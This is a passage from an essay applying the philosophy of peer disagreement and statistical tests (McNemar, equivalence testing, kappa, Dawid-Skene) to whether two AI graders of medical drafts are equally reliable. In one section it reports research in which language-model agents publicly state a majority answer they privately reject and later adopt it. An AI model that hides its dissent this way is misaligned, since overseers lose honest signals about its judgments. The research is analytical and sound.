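Qwen3.6-27B and Llama differed greatly in how they responded to another model's verdict when they could see their own first answers, but responded almost identically when those answers were hidden. On the dispositionalist account, this change in the prompt's layout would have made them epistemic peers. Yet it didn't change how reliable either model was on its own. Each model's first answers were the same in both conditions, and all of them were correct because the researchers had excluded questions that a model got wrong.

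Reading graders' internal states may help to detect when their agreement is superficial, but it isn't yet a better source of verdicts than their stated answers. Ni and Zou tested a similar approach in debates between three copies of the same model. In the first round after the copies saw each other's answers, the most common internal answer was no more accurate than the most common stated answer for any of the four models. For Qwen3.5-4B, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 76% for the stated answer.

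### When models keep their dissent to themselves

A simpler way to look for hidden disagreement is to ask the model in private. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied teams built from nine language models. In their main task, five copies of a model decided which of two job candidates was stronger. All five read a briefing that favoured the weaker candidate, and each also had some private clues. In each of three rounds of discussion, every copy gave a public answer and, in a separate request, an answer it was told nobody else would see.

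The researchers wanted to know when a team that starts with a wrong majority can recover. Their model of the process uses three rates:

- The withholding rate, *c*, is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority publicly states the majority's answer.
- The internalisation rate, *a*, is how often an agent that does this also adopts the majority's answer in private.
- The net correction rate, *γ*, measures how much more often agents that see open disagreement move to the right answer than away from it.

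If only a few agents are right, their number changes each round by a factor of about 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*. The term *ca* is the loss of correct agents who go along with the majority and come to agree with it, and (1 − *c*)*γ* is the gain from agents corrected by open dissent. The correct minority grows only if the rate of withholding, *c*, is below a critical rate of *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). For example, if *γ* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2, the critical rate is 60%. If *a* rises to 0.7, it falls to 30%.

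The further withholding was above the critical rate, the less discussion improved on a simple majority vote. This was true in the main task and on two of three other benchmarks, but unclear on the third. To test whether withholding was the cause, Mansuri and colleagues took agents from four models and replaced their public answers with the majority's answer. The benefit of discussion almost disappeared. Replacing public answers with private ones helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private, so there was little dissent to reveal.

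Turning reasoning off or down made discussion more useful for all six models tested, which seems to contradict Hussain and Nielbo's result. The tasks may explain the difference. Reasoning helped in subjects where a model could work out the answer alone, but in this study most agents lacked the clues they needed. Agents that reasoned were also more likely to internalise the majority's answer, and they tended to share clues that supported their own answer.

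The agents in these teams had matching dispositions but unequal reliability. All five were copies of the same model with the same instructions, but only some had enough clues to identify the stronger candidate. At the start, those agents were much more likely to be right than the others.

### Recording verdicts before the graders see each other's

These results strengthen the case for saving A's and B's verdicts before either grader sees the other's. Otherwise, the person who runs the service can't tell whether the graders agree because they judged the draft alike or because one influenced the other. Asking B for its private opinion afterwards wouldn't solve this, because in Mansuri and colleagues' experiment the private answers often moved towards the majority too. Soffer and colleagues recommend that every agent commit to an answer first, and that designers combine those answers before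 any discussion.

It is fairly easy to keep graders from seeing each other's scores. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), human examiners and 29 AI graders marked the same essays from the Thai bar exam. They all received the question, the grading rules, the official answer and the candidate's answer, but no one else's score. An automated system needs more care, because an earlier verdict can accidentally remain in the prompt. In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, one extra line among routine details about the draft gave a prior score. Whoever runs the grading should therefore check that the prompts contain no earlier scores, comments or labels, including those from the same grader's previous attempts.

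She can still let A and B respond to each other afterwards, as long as she stores their second verdicts separately from the first. She should also record what each grader saw, including whether the prompt named the other grader and whether it showed the grader's own first verdict, since either can change how often a grader switches.

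## Can peer status be judged without assuming who is right?

Suppose the person who runs the service goes through the saved verdicts and reads each disputed draft herself. She thinks the paracetamol draft is fine, so she records B's verdict as a mistake. If she has a long list of B's mistakes by the end of the week and concludes that B is not A's peer, her only evidence is that B disagreed with her.

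Philosophers usually describe this mistake from a disputant's point of view. I believe a claim and B denies it, so I conclude that B is wrong. I then infer that B isn't my peer and that I needn't take the disagreement seriously. B could say the same about me. Christensen points out that, used generally, this reasoning would let non-experts dismiss any number of people they regard as experts. To block it, he proposes a principle called Independence, or dispute-independence: when you assess someone's opinion about a claim to decide whether to change your own, you shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind your own opinion.

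Elga builds the same idea into the equal-weight view, on which you go by how reliable you thought you and your friend each were *prior* to working through the question. You can make this judgment afterwards if you set aside your reasoning about the question, which Elga compares to saying what you think of Jennifer Lopez, setting aside what the tabloids say about her. You can still consider your friend's training, her past results and how much coffee she has had.

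Some steadfast philosophers reject the principle. Ernest Sosa argues that if you think you are probably right, you are bound to think that anyone you know to believe the opposite is probably wrong. Martin (2020), in *What does determining that a disagreement is not a 'peer disagreement' mean?*, replies that holding a belief requires trusting yourself about it only while you hold it (few adults trust the opinions they held as teenagers), and doesn't require trusting yourself more than other people in general.

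Independence doesn't make the original evidence irrelevant, though Thomas Kelly has argued that it does. In his example, the evidence supports 20% confidence in a claim. One peer, Right, arrives at 20%, and the other, Wrong, arrives at 80%. On the equal-weight view both move to 50%, so Right's correct reading of the evidence seems to make no difference. Christensen answers that the view only covers how to respond to the disagreement. Wrong still has an earlier mistake to correct, so his 50% is less rational than Right's. Christensen adds that a third person who reads the evidence correctly should end up below 50%, because Right's opinion supports her reading while Wrong's counts against it. Right can't use her own opinion as an independent check on her reading.

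The person who runs the service is a third person of this kind. She may treat her own reading of a draft as one more opinion about it. But her list of B's mistakes is only as good as her readings, and she needs a reason to trust her readings that doesn't come from the same disputes. A pharmacist's list would be better evidence, because her training provides such a reason.

### When a verdict seems absurd

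Sometimes a verdict looks so wrong that it seems to show a fault in whoever gave it. Suppose you calculate that your share of a restaurant bill is $43, and your friend says it is $450, which is far more than the whole bill. It would be strange to treat the two answers as equally likely.

Christensen discusses a harder case, based on examples by Sosa, Jennifer Lackey and Bryan Frances. You work out the shares on paper, check them, and then repeat the calculation several times on a reliable calculator. You get $43 every time. Your friend seems to have been just as careful, but she says $45. Many people think you should lose hardly any confidence and should suspect that something odd has happened to her. But the only sign of this is her answer, which you believe is wrong, so you seem to be demoting her because she disagrees. Lackey concludes that Christensen should give up his principle.

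Christensen shares the intuition but thinks the principle survives. Two people who had really checked so carefully would almost never get different answers, so one of you probably wasn't paying attention, is drunk, or is joking. You can rule out most of these explanations for yourself but not for her. This reasoning depends on how reliable your method was and not on the figure of $43, so you could have worked it out before seeing the bill.

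An example with invented figures shows why it doesn't also apply to sums done once in the head. Suppose you and your friend each have a 5% chance of an ordinary slip and a 0.1% chance of a stranger error, and you can rule out nine-tenths of the stranger possibilities in your own case. If you disagree, you should be barely more than 50% confident that the mistake is hers, because slips are so much more common than stranger errors. If careful checking removes nearly all the slips, you should be about 91% confident.

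Elga treats absurd answers similarly. Before doing the sum, you would probably have said that if the two of you disagreed *and* her answer struck you as insane, you were more likely to be right. But if she finds your answer equally insane, and each of you had to concede about half the time in past disputes like this, then you are peers again, even though $450 looks absurd to you.

Christensen's wording of the principle may still need correction. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to it and defends a revised version that avoids them.

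His reply depends on knowing more about yourself than about your friend. The person who runs the service has no first-person knowledge of either grader, but she has records of both. If B fails a draft because of a sentence that isn't in it, she can check whether the whole draft reached B. If it didn't, that would be a good reason to discount the verdict, provided she applies the same check to A.

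### Ann, Beth and the rubric

Independence is easy to apply when the disputed question isn't tied to other disagreements. If two friends disagree about 5,243,324 × 922, each can set that calculation aside and still know how good the other is at multiplication. Independence is harder to apply in Elga's case of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. When Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still has her views on these other questions and still rates Beth by them.

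One objection is that Ann has no right to assume her other views are correct, since Beth disputes those too, so she should treat the whole cluster as one large question and set all of it aside. Elga replies that if she did, there would be no fact about what she thought of Beth. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but Ann's ethical outlook also helps decide whether that makes someone a better judge of ethics. The equal-weight view therefore doesn't tell Ann how to respond to the larger disagreement, and Elga concludes that it doesn't require her to suspend judgement.

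This is a weak defence of Ann's confidence. If she has no opinion of Beth's reliability once she sets aside the matters they dispute, she also has no independent reason to think herself more reliable. Simpson calls Elga's result "back to front", because it implies that people should take dissent seriously from those who share their outlook but can discount it from those who don't.

Graders that read the rubric differently can produce the same problem. Suppose A and B disagree about 60 drafts. Fifty of them leave out a warning, which B counts as a fault and A doesn't. The other ten are about doses, and each grader is right about five. Each grader is then right about 55 of the 60 drafts on its own reading of the rubric.

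It would be better to set aside all fifty drafts than one at a time, because otherwise the other 49 would still count as separate mistakes by whichever grader had the "wrong" reading, when they all repeat the same disagreement. The graders could then be compared on the remaining ten drafts, although ten are too few to show much. Unlike Ann and Beth, the person who runs the service can also ask whoever wrote the rubric whether a missing warning makes a draft unfit.

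### Standards and gold labels

Martin argues that the difficulty is general. To judge whether someone is well placed to answer a question, you need some idea of what answering it requires, such as which facts matter and which methods are sound. He calls this an epistemic framework. If the other person disputes your framework, you can't use it to rate her without assuming you are right about something she denies.

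Martin applies this even to the $450 bill. Christensen dismisses his friend's answer of $450 because it offends common sense, which he didn't use in working out his own answer of $43. Martin objects that the friend might have a different idea of how to pay a bill, or of what common sense is. Comparing abilities instead of opinions doesn't help either. You might think your friend isn't your peer because she did the sum hastily, but she could reply that such an easy sum doesn't require care. Martin concludes that calling someone a peer only ever means that she is as likely as you to be right *given* certain assumptions.

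That conclusion seems correct, but Martin overstates what follows from it. He says that dismissing the friend for flouting common sense is as partial as dismissing her for disagreeing, but he concedes that a deeper dispute about restaurant bills is unlikely. A misplaced decimal point explains the disagreement far better. Every test of peerhood needs assumptions, but both sides accept some of them, and those don't beg the question against anybody.

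Gold labels don't remove the need for assumptions either. If clinicians mark the disputed drafts without seeing the graders' verdicts, nobody has to assume that A is right in order to rate B, but the clinicians still have to decide what makes a draft unfit. If they don't count a missing warning as a fault, A will agree with their labels on 55 of the 60 drafts. Anyone who prefers B's reading will then disagree with the clinicians instead of with A.

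Whether this is a problem depends on what the disagreement is about. If it is about how cautious the service should be, the service can decide that for itself. It then probably needs to know whether A and B are peers at applying the rubric as these clinicians read it. But if the clinicians have a medical fact wrong, such as how often patients take paracetamol and a cold remedy together, no decision by the service can make their labels correct, and someone would have to look at evidence about patients.

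### Disagreeing or answering different questions?

Two graders can also reach opposite verdicts on whether a draft is "unfit" because they are answering different questions. If A looks only for false statements and B only for possible harm to the patient, they can disagree about the verdict on the paracetamol draft without contradicting each other. We can check by asking each grader the other's question. If A agrees that the warning is missing and B agrees that nothing in the draft is false, they agree about what the draft contains and differ only about what the rubric requires. Their opposite verdicts then don't show that either of them judges badly.

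*Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell the two situations apart. The study examined whether an AI judge and a human committee track the same thing when they assess peer reviews of papers submitted to conferences. The AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the quality of reasoning in 3,563 reviews on a scale from 1 to 5, without seeing the papers. Of the reviews, 3,462 were human reviews from three machine-learning conferences and 101 came from an AI reviewer.

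For the 2025 conferences, Chen and colleagues compared these scores with the committees' rankings of the papers, from ordinary posters up to talks, and found no detectable relationship. At each conference, the average scores for the different ranks were within 0.2 points of each other.

Chen and colleagues argue that the AI judge and the committees are not tracking the same quality. But the committees ranked papers, while the AI judge scored reviews. A mediocre paper can receive an excellent review, so the lack of a relationship between the ranks and the scores doesn't show that the AI judge and the committees disagree about anything.

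In another of their comparisons, the AI grader and the senior reviewers who oversee the process come closer to answering the same question. The senior reviewers had criticised 37 reviewers by name or number in their comments on papers. The AI grader gave those 37 about the same scores as it gave 109 others who had reviewed the same papers. The grader and the senior reviewers may really disagree about who reviews well, but the sample was too small to detect anything less than a fairly large difference in scores.

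It is also unclear what the AI grader's scores measure. The AI reviewer averaged 3.50 and the human reviewers 2.86, but review length and conference accounted for 74% of the gap. In a small test, the grader compared pairs of equally long reviews, one built around a specific, checkable fault and the other making minor requests. The first kind scored higher in 33 of 35 pairs. However, an earlier Claude model wrote both reviews in each pair, and the grader is from the same model family. The grader also never saw the papers, so we can't tell from its scores whether a criticism was correct.

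Even two versions of Claude seem to have interpreted the task differently. Besides scoring the reviews, the models sorted each one into one of four categories, such as (roughly) "analytical" or "impressionistic". Sonnet 4.6 and the older Sonnet 3.7 chose the same category for only 33% of 85 reviews (kappa 0.14). Sonnet 3.7 agreed much better with OpenAI's GPT-4o (kappa 0.58). One difference was that Sonnet 3.7 classed short reviews as containing no evaluation more often than Sonnet 4.6 did. One would have to settle what that category covers before asking which version is the better judge.

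### Bias in identifying peers

People may apply even agreed standards badly. King thinks that few people meet the conditions for peerhood. Betts argues that even two people who did meet them shouldn't be confident that they had recognised each other as peers, at least in disputes about beliefs they care about.

Betts's reason is that cognitive biases distort such judgements without our noticing. People misjudge their own abilities, and they let one good or bad impression of a person colour their view of everything else about her (the halo or horns effect). A track record is not a complete safeguard, because confirmation bias can affect how people assess it. People can't correct for these biases by introspection, because it doesn't reveal when a bias is at work. Betts concludes that people who want help with real disagreements would do better to look outside the literature on peers.

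His argument is weaker for graders. The person who runs the service probably has no cherished beliefs about A and B, and she can count their verdicts instead of relying on her memory. But B's fluent explanations could still sway her, or she might look harder for errors by the grader she already distrusts. Hiding the graders' names and explanations from whoever marks the drafts would remove much of that risk.

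### When nobody can tell

So we often can't tell whether someone is a peer. In *Unconfirmed peers and spinelessness*, Sherman (2015) calls people *unconfirmed peers* if we can neither identify them as peers nor rule them out. A and B are unconfirmed peers until somebody tests them.

One option is to trust your own judgement until you have reason to think the other person's is at least as good. Sherman attributes this view to Richard Foley, who argues that we can't avoid scepticism without trusting ourselves. Sherman replies that trusting human judgement in general, including your own, would be enough to avoid it. For a grading service, the nearest equivalent would be to keep siding with its current grader until it has evidence that a new one is at least as good.

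The opposite proposal is to presume that people are peers until there is evidence that they aren't. Simpson's view is close to this. Sherman objects that if we make either presumption, we claim knowledge we don't have and will often be wrong.

Martin also rejects the presumption of peerhood, but for a different reason. He argues that we already knew we might be mistaken, so we learn nothing new from a disagreement until we have assessed the other person. This seems too strong. Suppose you are 90% confident that a draft is fit, and you think it equally likely that the other grader is right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. If your errors are independent, learning that the other grader failed the draft should lower your confidence to about 79%. Someone's disagreement can therefore be informative even if you don't know how reliable they are, as long as you think they are probably better than chance.

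A third proposal is to hold a range of confidence instead of a single figure. If B could plausibly be right in 30% to 80% of its disputes with A, you would put the chance that B is right about this draft at 30% to 80%. Sherman thinks this might be the ideal response, but he doesn't rely on it because philosophers dispute whether such ranges make sense. A range can still be enough for a decision. If the service holds back any draft with more than a 20% chance of being unfit, it should hold back a disputed draft that B failed, because even the low end of the range is above 20%.

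Sherman proposes the "Earn-a-Spine View", on which you may give someone's opinion less weight than your own if you can say what makes you more likely to be right and are justified in believing it. Otherwise you should treat them as a peer. He extends Elga's point about the horse races, arguing that even 51% confidence in your own opinion, if you had no particular reason for it, would let you conclude from disagreements alone that you were the better judge.

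He also limits which reasons count. If your opponent denies that you have some advantage, or that it is an advantage, you can appeal to it only if you can support it with evidence or standards that you reasonably think she accepts. You can't suspect her of a failing if she has just as much reason to suspect you of it. You can't count your new research in your favour if she has probably been doing research too.

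One worry about this view is that ignorance makes it easier to justify keeping your opinion in a disagreement, because the less you know about your opponent, the easier it is to believe that you have an advantage over her. Sherman accepts this, but he thinks that stating your reason for believing you have an advantage at least exposes that reason to challenge, and that you must give it up if you can't defend it.

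Leaving the reason untested is harder to excuse with graders. Suppose the person who runs the service favours B because it is the newer model. That is a definite reason and might be a good one, but she can test it by having some of the disputed drafts marked and checking whether B was right more often. If it wasn't, she should stop giving B's verdicts extra weight.

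## How can peer status be tested on a given class of outputs?

To test whether A and B are peers, the person who runs the service needs a defined class of drafts, verdicts that each grader reached independently, and gold labels. She can then count how often each grader was right when they disagreed. People often misread the result, usually by taking the lack of a clear difference as proof that the graders are equal.

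### Choosing the drafts and collecting verdicts

The person testing for peer status should write down the class before looking at any verdicts, for example "replies to adults' questions about medicines, judged under the current rubric". Otherwise, she could easily draw the boundaries where the graders happen to perform equally well.

The drafts should be a random sample from that class. A sample of drafts that patients complained about would include more bad ones than usual, which favours the stricter grader. Each grader then judges every draft under the same rubric, in a separate request that omits the other grader's verdict, since seeing it could change the result.

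### Obtaining gold labels

Gold labels usually come from more than one person. For *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, at least two people independently marked each of 300 answers as correct or not, and a third settled any disagreements. For A and B, the labellers would be clinicians who can't see either grader's verdict.

If the only verdicts are fit and unfit, she needs labels only for the disputed drafts to compare the graders' accuracy, because the other drafts add the same amount to both scores. If the graders disagree about 60 of 400 drafts, 60 labels are enough. She should still include some drafts on which they agree, so that the clinicians can't tell which drafts are in dispute and she can estimate how often both graders are wrong.

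Labelling errors tend to make graders look more alike than they are, so unequal graders can look like peers. Suppose A is right in 75% of disagreements, but the clinicians mislabel one disputed draft in five, whichever grader was right. A will then seem to be right in only 65%. That error rate is plausible because disputed drafts are often the difficult ones, and the two physicians in *JHealthBench-L* agreed on only about three-quarters of their items.

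### McNemar's test

Suppose the clinicians label the 60 disputed drafts and find that A was right about 36 and B about 24. A's accuracy on the 400 drafts is therefore 3 percentage points higher. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, measures how surprising such a split would be if the graders were equally accurate. If *a* is the number of drafts that only A got right and *b* the number that only B got right, the test statistic is

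(*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*) = (36 − 24)² / 60 = 2.4.

Two equally accurate graders would produce a statistic at least this large about 12% of the time (p ≈ 0.12). Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if that figure is below 5%, which requires a statistic above 3.84. A split of 38 to 22 would have been enough. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, the usual advice is to calculate the probability exactly, as for a run of coin tosses.

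The 340 drafts on which the graders agreed don't appear in the formula, so a large sample can contain little evidence. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used McNemar's test to compare ways of prompting AI judges, also on 400 items, and estimated that a significant result would take roughly 40 to 50 items on which only one of the two methods was right. Significance also depends on how those items are split. A and B have 60 such drafts, but a split of 36 to 24 is not significant.

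### Why a non-significant difference doesn't establish equality

With a p-value of 0.12, the data are compatible with A and B being equally accurate, but also with A being clearly better. If A were right in 60% of disagreements, a test with 60 disagreements would give a significant result only about a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, she would need about 190 disagreements. Since A and B disagree on about 15% of drafts, she would have to grade about 1,300 drafts.

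A weak test can miss a real difference between two graders, so a non-significant result does not prove that they are peers. With only ten disagreements, even a split of seven to three would be non-significant.

A confidence interval gives a better idea of what the data can rule out. With *n* drafts in total, an approximate 90% interval for the difference in accuracy is

(*a* − *b*)/*n* ± 1.645 × √(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²/*n*) / *n*.

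The interval for the difference in accuracy between A and B is 3 ± 3.2 points, or about −0.2 to 6.2. It includes zero, so A and B could be equally accurate, but A could also be 6 points more accurate.

Failing to find a difference in quality isn't evidence of equality, and *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) handles this problem well. People compared pairs of texts on a five-point scale on which 3 meant equal quality. Conventional tests found no significant departure from 3 on any of eight measures. The researchers then tested for equality itself, and the texts passed on all eight.

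### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the graders differ by an important amount and requiring evidence against it. The usual procedure is called "two one-sided tests", and *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) credits it to Schuirmann (1987).

The first step is to choose a margin, the smallest difference in accuracy that would matter in practice, such as 5 points. One test is then run on the claim that A is at least 5 points more accurate than B, and another on the claim that B is at least 5 points more accurate than A. The graders count as equivalent only if both claims are rejected. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy to lie between −5 and 5.

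The interval for A and B runs up to 6.2, so the data don't rule out A being 5 points better (p ≈ 0.15), though they do rule out B being 5 points better. She has shown neither that the graders differ nor that they are equivalent within 5 points, and she needs more drafts. If the graders were equally accurate and disagreed on 15% of drafts, she would need about 510 drafts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. For a margin of 2 points, she would need about 3,200.

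Two things can count as equivalent even when there is enough data to detect a small difference between them. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared people's ratings of two models that adjust sound, using an equivalence margin of 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so one model seemed to be slightly better, but by less than the researchers had decided would matter.

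Equivalence also differs from non-inferiority, which requires only that one grader not be worse than another by more than the margin. *AltRA-Test* (2026) uses a non-inferiority test to decide whether a language model can replace a human annotator. The test measures how the replacement changes agreement within a panel, so a model that raises agreement passes. A second version also fails models that raise agreement by more than the margin, which cut the pass rate of a better model from 98.4% to 3.0%. Showing that B is not inferior may be enough if the service wants to replace A with a cheaper grader, but to call A and B peers, it also has to show that B is not better than A by more than the margin.

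### Who should choose the margin?

The clinicians and managers who are responsible for the consequences should set the margin, meaning how much extra error is acceptable, because statistics can't settle this. If the service grades 10,000 drafts a month, a difference of 5 percentage points means 500 more wrong verdicts a month, and some of these could lead to patients receiving dangerous advice. The companies that make the graders shouldn't set the margin, because they have an interest in the result.

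Researchers should also choose the margin before they see the data. Every dataset passes at some margin, so a margin chosen afterwards can always be set wide enough to pass. For A and B, the smallest margin that would have passed is about 6.2 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins calculated from its own data, but calls them "exclusion bounds" because they show only which differences the data rule out.

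One way to justify a margin is to compare it with how much human annotators disagree. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is smaller than the typical disagreement between annotators, and also reports results for margins of 5 and 7. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets the margin at a fraction of the variation among annotators, such as half. This method ties the margin to differences that people already tolerate, but it gives the widest margins where people are least consistent. A patient might not accept doctors' disagreements as a reason to use a less accurate grader.

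A margin for overall accuracy may also be the wrong kind of margin for peerhood. Since A and B disagree about only 15% of drafts, a 5-point lead would mean that A was right twice as often as B when they disagreed, and it would be strange to call them peers then. She could instead require that each grader be right in 40% to 60% of disagreements. A was right in 60% of the 60 disagreements, with a 90% interval from about 50% to 70%. Because that interval extends above 60%, the graders haven't met this standard either. Even if they were exactly equal, she would need about 210 disagreements for an 80% chance of showing that they meet it.

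### Comparing by direction and by subclass

She should next look at which grader passed each disputed draft, since this mattered in the example with 2,000 drafts even though the graders were equally accurate. Suppose the 60 disagreements divide like this:

| | A passes, B fails | A fails, B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Good drafts | 4 (A is right) | 8 (B is right) |
| Bad drafts | 16 (B is right) | 32 (A is right) |
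| Total | 20 | 40 |

The columns show that when the graders disagreed, whichever one failed the draft was right 80% of the time (16 of 20 cases for B and 32 of 40 for A). If these rates held up in new disputes, she could treat a fail the same way whoever gave it, but she should give it more weight than the pass. B's rate is based on limited evidence, though, and its 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92%.

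The graders disagreed on 48 bad drafts, of which A caught 32 and B caught 16. McNemar's test on these drafts alone gives a statistic of 5.3 (p ≈ 0.02), so A seems to be better at catching bad drafts. The overall comparison understated this difference because B did slightly better on the good drafts.

She can repeat the comparison for subclasses such as drafts about doses. Reading the disputed drafts also helps, because disagreements often cluster. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), an AI judge and a person sorted 521 details from references, such as document identifiers, into three categories. They disagreed about 102, and two patterns accounted for 66 of these. In one pattern, the two identifiers belonged to the preprint and the published version of the same work. The person recognised this, but the judge categorised them differently. Adding one sentence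 to the instructions might settle many such disputes.

Testing many subclasses can make equally accurate evaluators look different, or make their equivalence hard to confirm. If A and B are equally accurate on six topics, testing each topic for a difference has about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. If they must instead pass an equivalence test on all six, and they have an 80% chance of passing each, they will pass all six only about 26% of the time. *AltRA-Test* warns about the second problem when it tests a model separately for different groups of annotators. A tester should therefore choose a few important subclasses in advance and check any others that look interesting on new drafts.

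### Agreement is not peerhood

Evaluators often report how frequently two graders agree, because this doesn't require gold labels. Raw agreement can be misleading, since two graders who pass nearly everything will agree on most drafts even if they choose at random which few to fail. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

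Suppose A and B both passed 300 of the 400 drafts and both failed 40, so they agreed on 85%. Of the 60 disputed drafts, A passed 20 and B passed the other 40, so A passed 80% of all drafts and B passed 85%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass 68% and both fail 3%, so they would agree on 71% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or about 0.48.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) points out that kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, because chance agreement is high when most items get the same label. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), pairs of AI judges agreed on over 95% of nearly 11,000 items, but their kappas were only 0.75 to 0.79.

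Neither measure shows whether two graders are peers. If A had been right in all 60 disagreements, kappa would still be 0.48, because it doesn't depend on which grader was right. If 30 of the 300 drafts that both graders passed lack an important warning, those 30 shared errors still count as agreement. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* makes the general point that agreement among AI judges "shows reliability, not validity".

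Agreement with existing labels can mislead in a similar way when most of those labels are right. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether AI graders could find the faulty items in a benchmark of sentence pairs. About 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, so a grader that flagged nothing would be right on about 94.5% of them. A panel of language models flagged only 1.7% of the pairs. Even if every flag had been correct, the panel would have missed more than two-thirds of the faulty ones.

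### Two judges that share a first stage

Two judges can also agree because they rely on the same faulty information. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out simulated physics experiments 1,850 times. GPT-5.2 graded every run in two stages. It first reviewed the agent's code and what happened when the code ran, then used that review and a rubric to give a score from 0 to 4.

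To check the scores, Cai and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5.4, regrade 207 of the runs. It gave the same score as GPT-5.2 on 163 of them, or 79%. It scored 37 runs one point higher, one run two points higher and six runs one point lower.

The judges rarely disagreed, but GPT-5.4 was the more lenient judge in 38 of their 44 disagreements, which is far too uneven to be chance. This doesn't show which judge was more accurate, because there were no human scores to compare them with. The difference had little effect on the ranking of the agents, whose top two and bottom two stayed the same.

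The more serious limitation is that GPT-5.4 repeated only the second stage, so both judges received the same first-stage review. If that review missed an error in the code, both could score the run too high and still agree. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't detect this kind of bias. The audit therefore shows how similarly two models apply a rubric to the same review, but not how similarly they would grade a run from the beginning.

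The same thing could happen with A and B if another model summarised each draft before they saw it. To test them as complete graders, she would have to give them both the original draft or let each write its own summary.

### When a grader disagrees with itself

A language model can give different verdicts on the same draft, so some of the disagreement between A and B may not come from any difference between them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this inconsistency by asking two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions. Each model judged each pair 50 times.

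Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of a model's verdicts on a pair that differ from its most common verdict. The average was 13.6%. The rate was close to zero for about half of the questions, but above 20% for 28% of them, and it reached 56% for one question. A rate above 50% is possible because the models could also declare a tie. Setting the models to give their most probable output, rather than sampling at random, reduced the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

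These figures probably exaggerate how unstable graders usually are. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were hard to separate and varied which came first, so some of the flips may be due to the order. Both models are also fairly old and from one company. But the study shows that graders with similar average flip rates can differ on particular types of question. The two models' overall rates were 13.3% and 13.9%, yet on reasoning questions the rate was 11% for GPT-4o-mini and 32% for GPT-4.1-mini, and on coding questions it was 39% and 22%, respectively. There were only three questions of each type, so the exact figures are unreliable.

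Even slightly inconsistent graders can disagree often. If a grader had a 10% chance of departing from its usual verdict on each draft, two runs of that grader would disagree on about 18% of drafts, or 72 of 400, which is more than the 60 on which A and B disagreed. She should therefore run each grader twice to measure how often it disagrees with itself before concluding that A and B judge differently.

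She can also run each grader several times and use its most common verdict. In Yagubyan's study, it took 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the most common verdict from all 50. For the less stable questions, even 50 runs weren't enough. Repeated runs make a grader more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since they won't correct an error it makes every time, such as overlooking missing warnings. If the service will use single verdicts, she should test single verdicts. If she grades 400 drafts five times each, her sample is still 400 drafts, and entering all 2,000 verdicts into McNemar's test as if they were separate would make the result look much more certain than it is.

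### Scores that bunch in the middle

Peer status is also harder to test when graders give scores instead of verdicts, because language models tend to pull extreme ratings towards the middle of the scale, and some do this more than others.

Suppose A uses the whole range from 1 to 5, while B's scores are always half as far from 3 as A's. When A gives 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, B gives 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 or 4. Their scores are perfectly correlated, so they rank every draft in the same order. But B looks stricter than A if the pass mark is 4, because B fails every draft that A scores 4, and more lenient if the pass mark is 2, because B passes every draft that A scores 1.

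If graders A and B both give scores that average 3, they would pass an equivalence test on their averages even if they often reached opposite verdicts. Comparing the verdicts that their scores lead to is a better test. If B's scores differ from A's only in being compressed into a narrower range, the evaluator could use one set of drafts to choose a separate pass mark for B, and then compare the two graders' verdicts on another set.

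### Estimating accuracy without gold labels

When nobody can supply gold labels, a method proposed in 1979 by the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene can estimate the accuracy of several graders from their verdicts alone. The method can start by treating the majority verdict on each draft as correct and estimating each grader's error rates on that basis. It then uses the error rates to calculate how likely each draft is to be good. These probabilities give better estimates of the error rates, and the two steps repeat until the figures stop changing.

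A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose each grader is equally accurate on good and bad drafts, and the graders' errors are independent within each group. A grader's *edge* is twice its accuracy minus one, which is 0 for a grader that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Twice the rate at which two graders agree, minus one, equals the product of their edges.

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of drafts, A and a third grader, C, on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's edge:

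0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

A's edge is therefore 0.8, so A is 90% accurate. The same calculation, which uses no labelled drafts, gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

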